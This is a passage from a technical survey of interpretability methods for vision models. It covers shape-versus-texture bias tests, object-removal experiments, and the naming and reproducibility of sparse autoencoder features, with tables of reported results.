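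Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of random paintings chose the shape 81% of the time, so the bias was not built into the architecture.

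These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and there may be many of those. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of convolutional networks that could answer with any of their labels. On average, the networks gave the shape's label for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's label for 21%.

### Why a forced choice doesn't measure reliance

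Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a model may prefer the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without relying on it more in ordinary pictures. Forcing a choice between cues also hides how much the losing cue contributes. Suppose an animal's shape adds 2 points to its class score and its skin or fur adds 3. A cat with elephant skin then scores 2 for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the model answers "elephant" every time and appears not to use shape. Yet in an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape supplies 2 of the 5 points.

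They also found three problems with the images and the procedure:

- The "texture" carries colour and pieces of shape with it. In one picture, the chair texture on a boat includes recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills far more of the picture than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

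Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels (local shape). They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. As a check, they repeated some tests with other edits, such as rotating the pieces, blurring the picture or shuffling its colour channels.

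Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs into the same 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
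| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape reduced every model's performance the most, and CLIP's results were closest to people's. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in training, so the difference in their results shows that training matters a great deal. However, Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble their tests.

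The gap in importance between local shape and texture may be smaller than the table suggests, because the edits were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the original shape information, while a bilateral filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left 52% of the texture. The photographs were also mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture overall and in 88% of the classes, but texture mattered more than it did in the 16-category test. Zebras were among the exceptions, with local shape mattering unusually little.

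Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted many bottles side by side as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. The original claim was that texture matters more than *global* shape, and the basic ResNet-50 did lose slightly more accuracy from reducing texture than from disrupting an object's outline. The newer results are good evidence against describing these networks as texture detectors, but they don't show that the networks recognise whole objects as people do.

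### Other cues, other kinds of picture

The same tests gave different results for medical images and for satellite or aerial images, so which features matter depends on the task as well as the network. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets of each kind and compared the results with those for five datasets of everyday photographs. On everyday photographs, the networks relied most on local shape. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, which include blood cells and skin lesions, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Reducing texture hurt performance most in remote sensing, where classes such as farmland have no characteristic outline.

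This also explains why the colour results don't conflict with the blue jay edit. A network can recognise a bird in greyscale and still need blue to tell a jay from a nutcracker.

Kim, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, instead shows the network one cue at a time. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels, so a correct label in second place scores 0.5. For a standard ResNet-50, texture contributed 0.49 of the combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

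That result is closer to evidence of sufficiency, while Burgert and colleagues tested necessity. It shows that the network can use either cue when the other is missing, but not how much it relies on each in an ordinary image of a strawberry. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that, across 86 networks, a single shape-against-texture score did not fully explain how well a network handled the arrangement of a whole object.

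### Removing an object from the scene

Image edits can also test whether a model relies on an object's surroundings. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) removed one object at a time from photographs and used an inpainting network to fill the hole with plausible background.

For classification, they compared a picture with the object removed to pictures that kept the object but lost something near it. In one photograph, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 when they removed the keyboard and 1.99 when they kept it but removed the monitors. For 34% of the objects they tested, the picture without the object scored higher than at least one picture that still contained it. For computer mice the figure was over 90%, even though the classifier did very well on mice by the usual measure. Some of these failures could come from imperfect removal, since a leftover shadow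 or cable might still suggest a keyboard.

The segmentation test measured how often removing one object changed another class's IoU by more than a set threshold. Removing cars did so for the road in 21% of pictures and for the sidewalk in 22%. In some pictures, the model labelled part of the road "sidewalk" after the car was removed. Most pairs of classes showed little effect, which counts against inpainting disrupting segmentation in general. But inpainting fills the car's place with generated road, so it might still cause errors for roads in particular.

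Shetty and colleagues checked this with real photographs. They also trained a second model on pictures with objects removed, which should make it rely less on context.

| | Road IoU, with cars | Road IoU, no cars | Sidewalk IoU, with cars | Sidewalk IoU, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The second model did better on streets without cars, so the dependence on cars was real. But it closed only 0.04 of the original 0.18 gap for roads. The rest may be due to confounding, because roads without cars are often country lanes or other scenes that are harder to segment anyway.

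In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) extended object removal to models that describe pictures. They used a modern image generator to make 1,306 edited versions of 307 scenes. For 19 models and for people, they scored each object by how much removing it changed the meaning of the description. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. The models' descriptions depended more on large, central objects and less on whether a person was present.

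In one scene, removing a fishing rod led people to describe the remaining equipment as trash. Models often still inferred that someone had been fishing, and some mentioned the missing rod. A small change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the object, because the model may have reconstructed it from the rest of the scene. Wen and colleagues also compared three kinds of attention-based heat map with the removal scores in one model. All three correlated negatively with the scores, which is further reason not to read such maps as measures of reliance.

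### What else the edit changes

Even a careful image edit changes more than the property it is meant to change. Shuffling the pieces of a picture adds straight edges between them and breaks up any texture larger than a piece. Blurring a landing gear removes both its shape and its texture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which masking a small part of a picture made convolutional networks choose the wrong class, whichever part was masked, so the networks seemed to be responding to the mask itself.

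Image edits need the same kinds of controls as internal edits. A researcher can remove an irrelevant object of the same size, or cut out the object and paste it back unchanged to measure the effect of the editing process. Repeating the edit with a second inpainting model also helps, because two models are unlikely to leave the same traces.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

Few studies have tested the same features both by editing the image and by editing the features directly. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did so in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, using a model that plans a car's path from front-camera images, the car's recent motion and its intended route. They trained an SAE on the vector from which the model produces its plan. They then edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how much each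 SAE feature changed. Separately, they strengthened the same features one at a time and measured the change in braking.

If the edited pictures make the car brake through these features, strengthening a feature that rises with a red light should increase braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the feature's response to the light and its effect on braking was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the variation. How strongly a feature responds to a red light therefore tells us little about whether it makes this model brake. Many such features may represent the light without affecting the plan, or affect it only in combination with others.

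Image edits and feature edits disagreed more in the aircraft study, where blurring the area around a feature changed 22% of labels and suppressing the feature changed none. They agreed better in the experiment on written words in CLIP. Adding one large word to the photographs lowered accuracy, and suppressing the text direction recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

| Image edit | Internal edit | What it suggests about reliance |
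|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Changes it in the same way | The model probably relies on the property, at least partly through this feature |
| Changes the output | Has little effect | The model uses the property through other features, the SAE captured only part of it, or the image edit did other damage |
| Has little effect | Changes the output | The feature can affect the output, but it may stand for something else, the model may infer the property from context, or the internal edit may have created unnatural activations |
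| Has little effect | Has little effect | There is no evidence of reliance, but another cue may be hiding it |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that relied on two cues. When only one was edited, the other still indicated the original class, and the label changed about half the time. Editing both cues together, in the picture or in the network, would be a better test.

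Agreement can also be a coincidence, since editing the image and editing the feature can lower the same score for different reasons. To test whether the two effects are connected, a researcher could combine the edits by recolouring the jay grey, checking that "blue feathers" weakens, and then restoring that feature to its original strength while the picture stays grey. If recolouring lowers the "blue jay" score from 10 to 6 and restoring the feature raises it to 9, the feature can account for three-quarters of the drop. If the score stays at 6, the model was using the blue in some other way.

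## How can one tell what the edited feature represents?

The tests so far assume that names such as "blue feathers" are correct. But colours, poses and places occur together in photographs, so an edit can change the output as predicted even if the feature's name is wrong. Choi and Lim (2025) report in *ConceptScope* that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and 15% are underwater scenes. Suppose a researcher finds a feature whose example images all show turtles on sand, names it "turtle shell" and suppresses it, and the "sea turtle" score falls. The score could fall just as much if the feature represented sand and the model relied on that background, rather than on the animal itself, to identify sea turtles.

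Naming a feature after a property implies both that the property activates the feature and that editing the feature changes that property in the model's representation. Either claim can be true without the other, so each needs its own test.

### Turning edited activations back into a picture

Gu and colleagues use RecSAEI (reconstructive SAE intervention) to make the effect of an edit visible. They multiply a feature's strength by a factor in the patches where it is strongest, then run the vision transformer's last layer on the result. A separately trained decoder turns the resulting patch vectors into an image. They make one image with the feature turned down and another with it turned up, and compare the two.

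One feature in a bird dataset was most active on pale tail feathers. Its example images also fit other interpretations, because the birds differed in tail position, tail prominence and whether they were flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which supports "white tail feathers" over "bird in flight". In another case, two features were active on nearly the same parts of nearly the same images. Editing one changed whether a pattern was present, and editing the other changed how dense it was.

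But the decoder is a different network from the task head, and it has learned what real photographs look like. If white tails usually come with a dark band, the decoder might add the band even though the edit didn't include one. It could also hide an odd change that a classifier would respond to. The pictures are good evidence of what a feature represents, but they don't show how a particular task head uses it.

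### Do the pictures help to predict when a feature is active?

Gu and colleagues tested this with a guessing task. An evaluator, the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra, received some evidence about a feature and two new photographs, and had to say which photograph activated the feature more. The two photographs were similar overall, but the feature was less than 15% as strong in one as in the other. For each dataset and encoder, the test covered 1,000 features with five pairs each. These are the percentages of correct answers for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

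| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Images with strong activity | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Images with strong and weak activity | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

When the evaluator already had images with strong and weak activity, adding the edited pictures raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on birds and cars but lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet. With a second encoder, SigLIP 2, accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Each percentage has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so improvement in seven of the eight comparisons is more convincing than any single gain. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's coarser categories make its pairs easier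 to tell apart without extra help, but this explains a small gain better than it explains a loss.

Ordinary photographs in which the feature was weakly active helped much more than the edited pictures, raising accuracy by 6.7 points on NABirds. A researcher without a decoder can therefore get most of the benefit by comparing images that activate a feature with images that don't.

The test has two gaps that matter for the turtle problem. It left out features with more than 20% of their activity on the background, so it didn't cover confusions between an animal and its surroundings. It also didn't show the evaluator pictures from edits to the wrong feature, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing the right feature.

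A short name also loses information, so even a well-chosen label such as "white tail feathers" may leave out part of what the feature responds to. In a smaller test with 200 features, the evaluator was right 72.9% of the time when it saw all the images and 67.1% of the time when it had a one-sentence description based on the same images.

### Does the picture contain the intended change?

Gu and colleagues also ran the edited pictures back through the encoder and the SAE. A feature they had turned up should be stronger in the new picture than in an unedited reconstruction.

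| Target | Moved the intended way | Rose steadily with edit strength | Average rank correlation with edit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch feature | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| [CLS] feature | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

Random changes would go the intended way about half the time, so 64.4% is a modest result. In more than a third of cases, the patch feature moved the wrong way or not at all. Anyone who uses such a picture to name a feature should first check that the picture passes this test.

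The result for [CLS] features comes from a different kind of edit. The decoder takes only patch vectors, so editing the final [CLS] token can't change the picture. Gu and colleagues instead look for patch features that affect the target [CLS] feature. They give patch feature $k$ the score

$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p} \big|\,z_{p,k}\,(g_p\cdot w_k)\,\big|$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is its strength in patch $p$, $w_k$ is its decoder direction, and $g_p$ is the rate at which the target changes with the patch's vector. The sum covers the patches that affect the target most. They then combine the decoder directions of the highest-scoring features, often 128 or more, into one edit. The higher agreement may therefore reflect the combined edit, and doesn't show that [CLS] features have clearer meanings than patch features.

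One of these edits changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots, and another made car headlights taller and brighter. Relative to the size of the edit, the highest-scoring patch features changed the target about ten times as much as random active ones. In three examples, the top-scoring patch feature was the same "Elsewhere" feature, a kind that Fel and colleagues found to be active mainly away from the object. So "grey neck" may accurately describe the most visible effect of an edit but still be an incomplete name for the [CLS] feature.

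It is worth running the picture through the encoder again because a researcher who relied on the internal measurement alone could choose the worse edit. Gu and colleagues tried a simpler edit that moved the patches directly along $g_p$, the direction that raises the target fastest. The target rose by 342.5 on average inside the network, but in the resulting pictures it was 18.5 lower than in the unedited reconstructions. An equally large edit that combined 256 patch features raised the target by only 99.8 inside the network but by 33.9 in the pictures.

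### Asking a language model to describe the edit

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando and colleagues identify a feature with a verbal description instead of a decoded picture. They add the feature to the image model's representation of a blank white image, and a language model describes the result. The method uses no example images, so backgrounds shared by such images can't bias the description.

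One can grade a description of a feature by generating pictures from it and estimating the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. This probability is the description's score, and 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five strongest example images, with heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
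| The same images with the feature added | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The blank image was the weakest source of descriptions, but those descriptions did depend on the feature. In a separate test on 1,000 Gemma features, they scored 0.691, compared with 0.439 when the researchers added a random direction of the same length instead. Combining the edit with example images worked best, perhaps because the edit draws attention to what the images have in common.

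The blank image was most useful for background features. For one feature, the example images led to a description of a bird on a flowering branch, while the blank image led to a description of dense branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features where the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active regions. With InternVL3, heat maps led to an animal description for 41.7% of these features where steering had given a background one. When the researchers hid the inactive patches instead of colouring the active ones, this fell to 6.3%, so most of these errors could be avoided without any edit.

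The language model can also describe things that aren't in the image. Given a plain white image with no feature added, the largest Gemma model described a bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly described an empty image. A description of a bird is therefore weak evidence unless the model describes the unedited image differently. A blank image may also fail to reveal some features. For example, a feature that makes existing feathers whiter would have nothing to change in a white image.

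The description from the example images usually scored better when it resembled the one from the blank image. A researcher could require the two descriptions to agree before testing whether a named feature affects a classifier.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Heat maps can also mislead when a feature is non-local, meaning that it is strongest in one place because of something elsewhere in the picture. To find the source, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* traces a feature's strength back through CLIP's layers and estimates how much each patch of the original image contributed to it.

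One feature, which the paper names "Despair", was strongest on a patch of floor in the background, but its activation was attributed to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The paper reports that the feature is active only when the pills appear with a frowning face. Another feature, which looked like a detector for open mouths, was active only when the eyes and nose of a roaring face were also present.

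This kind of credit is only an estimate, but the earlier patch-by-patch test supports it. Adding patches in order of credit worked better across layers than adding them in order of activity, and it helped a little even for features that were strongest in the expected place. The partly blank images are unlike real photographs, but both orderings were tested with such images.

The mismatch was uncommon. The researchers inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and found few mismatches before layer 9. The rate peaked at about 14% in layer 22. These counts depend on subjective judgements about a small sample.

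If suppressing "Despair" on the floor patch changed the output, that would not show that the model relies on the floor. Methods that test a feature by covering part of the image have the same problem. To separate turtle features from beach features, Choi and Lim hide the region where a feature is active, then hide everything else, and compare CLIP's confidence in the class. For a feature like "Despair", the first step would cover the floor and leave the pills visible.

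### Checking features against human labels

Another way to test a name is to compare the feature with labels that people have already given to images. Researchers often use the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's active images that have the labelled property, and $R$ is the share of images with the property on which the feature is active. If a "striped" feature is active on 50 images, 40 of them striped, and the collection has 80 striped images, then $P = 0.8$, $R = 0.5$ and $F_1 \approx 0.62$.

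Choi and Lim's results are fairly encouraging. They used training images to choose the one CLIP feature that best matched each label, and the average F1 over six datasets was 0.72. It was 0.83 for objects and 0.78 for backgrounds, but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for facial expressions. Feature names may therefore be more reliable for objects than for textures, although the datasets also differ in difficulty. Even a good match may only reflect what tends to appear together in the photographs. For example, a feature that represents beaches would predict the label "sea turtle" quite well.

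*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests what features represent by changing one property of an image at a time. The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, such as a bird with a solid breast pattern and the same bird with a spotted one, or a scene with and without an object. They removed failed edits using an automatic classifier and manual checks. If the features matched to a property represent it, they should respond when it changes.

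Their score is $\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$, where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in the share of pictures on which at least one feature matched to the added property is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed property. Suppose "spotted" features are active on 10% of the pictures before the change and 50% after it, while "solid" features fall from 60% to 30%. The score is then $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

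Features that matched the labels well usually responded well on the bird pairs, but there was a striking exception. With one common type of SAE, larger dictionaries gave better matches up to 2,048 features, while the response to changed pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the object pairs, match quality was a poor guide to the response. A feature can therefore agree with the label "spotted breast" across many photographs without responding reliably when a breast becomes spotted. (The next section returns to the effects of dictionary size.)

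These image pairs test only the first of the two claims, which is about what activates a feature. Klotz and colleagues suggest that researchers could test the second by editing the matched features and checking whether a classifier for the property changes its output.

Many properties have no labels, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried to automate the judgement of what a feature represents. They divided each image into 16 squares, captioned every square and gave a language model each caption with the feature's strength in that square. The model proposed a name for the feature, then used it to predict the strengths in new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

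In a user study with 16 people, the model's scores for 14 images correlated with the people's scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is limited support for the method, because the interval is wide and the images covered only two features, "branches" and "water". Across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are easy to name. But a low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless, because the captions may have left out the property it represents.

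### When one concept is spread over several features

Even an accurate name can cover only part of a concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes three common problems with SAE features, which the table illustrates with birds and shapes.

| Problem | Example | Effect of suppressing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Separate features for pale yellow and bright yellow | Only one shade goes |
| Absorption | "Yellow feathers" is inactive on goldfinches because a "goldfinch" feature covers them | Nothing changes on goldfinches |
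| Composition | One feature for "red triangle" | The colour and the shape go together |

Absorption is easy to miss because the example images all show yellow feathers, and nothing in them indicates that goldfinches are missing. Sparsity encourages absorption because an SAE can use one fewer active feature when its "goldfinch" feature also represents the yellow.

Klotz and colleagues found signs of splitting when they matched each label to a group of up to three features. They first picked the feature that best matched the label, then set aside the labelled images on which it was active and looked for another feature to cover the rest. They stopped when adding a feature no longer improved the F1 score. Groups matched the labels better than single features in all four types of SAE they tested.

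Splitting also happens within a single picture. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that a feature for grass can be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other features are active instead. They trace part of the problem to the training loss, which adds up a separate error for each patch. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves this loss unchanged, so training doesn't favour using the same feature for neighbouring patches of grass, even though neighbouring patches have related activations in a vision transformer.

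Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's feature strengths into a part that should resemble its neighbours' and a part for local details. For the first part, the loss includes a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the lists of shared strengths for neighbouring patches, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight given to that pair. A second penalty encourages the local part to differ between neighbours.

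Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 and ADE20K, the model family and scene dataset of the sand experiment. For each class, they calculated the best single feature's F1 score as a percentage of the score of a linear classifier trained on the activations. With one common type of SAE, the average rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, but reconstruction became less accurate, mostly for fine detail. The new features therefore match labelled regions better, but they didn't test whether suppressing these features has a cleaner effect on a segmentation map.

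The sand experiment could be misread if the "sand" feature has holes, meaning sandy patches where it is inactive. Suppressing the feature may leave the labels of those patches unchanged. A researcher might then conclude that the model recognises them from the nearby sea, when another feature was representing the sand there.

The same problem can produce a misleading null result in a classifier. Suppose yellow adds 3 points to a kingbird's score through three features, which contribute 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the kingbird leads its closest rival by 2. If the rival's score doesn't change, suppressing the first feature reduces the lead to 0.8 and leaves the label unchanged, but suppressing all three puts the kingbird behind by 1. The first test alone would wrongly suggest that the label doesn't depend on yellow.

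Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher can check whether the edit removed the yellow by training a linear classifier to detect yellow feathers from the unedited activations, then applying it to the edited ones. If the classifier still detects yellow feathers, the null result is weak evidence about whether the model needs yellow. This is a realistic concern because in Klotz and colleagues' tests, linear classifiers trained directly on the activations identified the labelled properties much better than any group of SAE features did.

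The next step would be to suppress the whole group of features that match "yellow", including any that are active only on particular species. The group may also contain information about those species, so suppressing it could change the label for reasons unrelated to colour. A good control would be to make equally large edits to groups of features that don't represent yellow but are for the same species.

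## Does the result survive a change of dictionary, layer or edit strength?

An SAE starts from random numbers, so a different random seed leads to a different dictionary. Suppose a researcher suppresses "blue feathers" in one SAE and the label changes from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker. A colleague trains a second SAE on the same activations, suppresses its "blue feathers" feature, and the label stays the same. The first result still holds, because subtracting that vector does change the label. But the claim that the model recognises jays by their blue feathers is now much weaker, because the vector may reflect how the first SAE happened to divide up the activations rather than how the model uses them.

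The researcher chooses the layer, the size of the dictionary, the strength of the edit and the method for picking the feature. Each of these choices can change the result.

### How much do dictionaries differ?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 features for the same part of a language model shared only 30% of their features when trained with different random seeds. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) raised the same problem for large vision models. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, compared language and vision models and found that inconsistent features were especially common in vision. In a standard SAE with 12,288 features, trained on CLIP, only about 4,000 features had a close counterpart in the SAEs trained with other seeds.

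Choi and colleagues suspect the encoder, which computes every feature strength in a single step. This is less accurate than searching for the best strengths for each input, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit the inaccurate strengths. When they replaced the encoder with such a search, about 9,000 features had close counterparts. They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known directions, where dictionaries that agreed more across seeds usually recovered the true directions better (correlation 0.90).

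Even when a dictionary's features are consistent across seeds, they depend on its size. Choi and colleagues found that, with the new method, a "Golden Retriever" feature in a dictionary of 3,072 features corresponded to six in a dictionary of 12,288, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Suppressing one feature would therefore test a different hypothesis in each dictionary. They compared the features' directions and strengths but didn't edit any.

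### Same direction, different effect

Two features can have the same direction and still have different effects, because they can be active on different patches. Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a jay's wing, its tail, the sky and a branch. A feature in one SAE has strengths (2, 2, 0, 0) on these patches. Its counterpart in another SAE has the same direction but strengths (0, 2, 2, 0). Suppressing the first feature changes the wing and tail patches, while suppressing the second changes the tail and sky patches. If the classifier depends on the wing, only the first edit will change the label.

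Li measures this kind of disagreement with the layer error,

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, and $r$ is the length of the second list divided by that of the first. In the example, $c = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 4/8 = 0.5$, so the layer error is 1. The squared difference between the edits is as large as the squared size of the first edit, although their directions are identical.

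### Repeating an edit in another SAE

Li then tested whether suppressing a feature in one SAE has the same effect on the image model as suppressing its counterpart in another. The experiment had three settings, each with five SAEs trained from different seeds. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each feature with one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The matching was one-to-one across the whole dictionary and maximized the total cosine similarity between matched decoder directions.

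For each pair, Li suppressed the first feature on every token and recorded the change $\delta$ in all the model's output tokens. Li then did the same with the matched feature, which gave a change $\delta'$, and computed the output error over 500 images that had not been used to train the SAEs:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. If the second edit produced exactly half the change of the first, the pair would just pass.

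| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |
| Control: random dictionary, of 3,200 pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control: SAE trained on artificial tokens, of 2,560 pairs | – | 0 | 1 |
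| Control: shuffled matches, of 1,536 pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The artificial tokens were random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real ones. The shuffled control kept the trained SAEs but gave each feature another feature's match. Together, the controls show that pairs rarely pass by chance. The main result also held on 500 new images, where 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed in the three settings. A stricter limit of 0.1 or a looser one of 0.5 changed the shares but not the order of the settings.

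The third setting was the only one in which most features (57.5%) passed in all four other SAEs. A researcher who suppresses one feature in one SAE therefore can't assume the effect would recur with another seed.

Few of the failures occur because the second SAE splits a concept among several features. Li tested this by replacing the match with the best weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, and the number of passing pairs rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852.

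Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and found that the features that rarely recurred still lay in much the same subspace each time. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li's result, because Li's test also requires features to be active on the same inputs, and features can span the same subspace without doing so. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the features that rarely recurred. If vision models behave similarly, the edits with the largest effects may also be the most repeatable.

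A feature can pass Li's test without being important. The test measures output error relative to the size of the first effect, so two features that barely change the output can still pass. Two edits that pass can also produce different labels. Suppose the blue jay leads by 2 points and the first edit lowers its lead by 3, which changes the label. A matched edit with half the effect passes, but it lowers the lead by only 1.5, so the label stays blue jay. Li compared the model's output vectors and did not attach a classifier.

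The layer error can screen pairs quickly because computing it doesn't require running the later layers. With the same limit of 0.25, it wrongly predicted the full test's outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. But one pair with a layer error of only 0.178 kept failing the full test on new images, with an output error of 0.451, so important edits still need the full test.

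### Layer and dictionary size

Li developed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 40.5% of pairs passed. Compared with that setting, moving to layer 6 lowered the share to 12%, halving the dictionary raised it to 70%, and switching to SigLIP hardly changed it.

Edits were more repeatable in later layers and smaller dictionaries, but layer and dictionary size may not be the reason, because the settings differed in other ways too. The SAEs at layer 6 averaged 552 active features per token, compared with 76 in the half-size dictionaries. An edit at layer 6 also passes through six later layers, compared with one for an edit at layer 11.

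The extra layers can't explain the whole drop. Li called a match strong if the cosine was above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder directions, which determine what each feature responds to. Layer 6 had 512 strong matches, compared with 1,301 in the development setting, and this count doesn't depend on the later layers. However, only 59% of the strong matches at layer 6 passed, compared with about 80% in the development setting, so the later layers may have added to the disagreement. Training SAEs at both layers with the same number of active features would help separate these explanations.

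The percentages may also depend on the amount of training data. Li's SAEs were trained on 4,000 images, or about a million tokens for DINOv2, while Stevens and colleagues used 100 million patch vectors. More varied data might make SAEs agree more. The bird experiment also used a much larger dictionary and a different model, so its features could be more or less repeatable than Li's.

An edit's effect can depend on the layer even when the SAE isn't in question. Joseph and colleagues asked CLIP to tell waterbirds from land birds in pictures that combined birds with water or land backgrounds. On the hardest combination, CLIP was right only 22.4% of the time. Suppressing background features at layer 2 raised this to 24.6%, but at six of the 12 layers the edit didn't change accuracy at all. A researcher who tried only layer 11 might have concluded that the background didn't matter. When they accepted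 a loss of up to four points on the other combinations, Joseph and colleagues got their best result, 36.6%, at layer 5.

The best layer was different in another task, in which CLIP classified the gender of celebrities while its features for blond hair were suppressed. Editing at layers 7 and 8 raised accuracy on the worst group from 77.8% to 81.1%. The reported percentages fit a group of 180 pictures, so the improvement may be only six pictures. With gains this small, the exact ranking of the layers is uncertain.

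### What should be equal when edits are compared?

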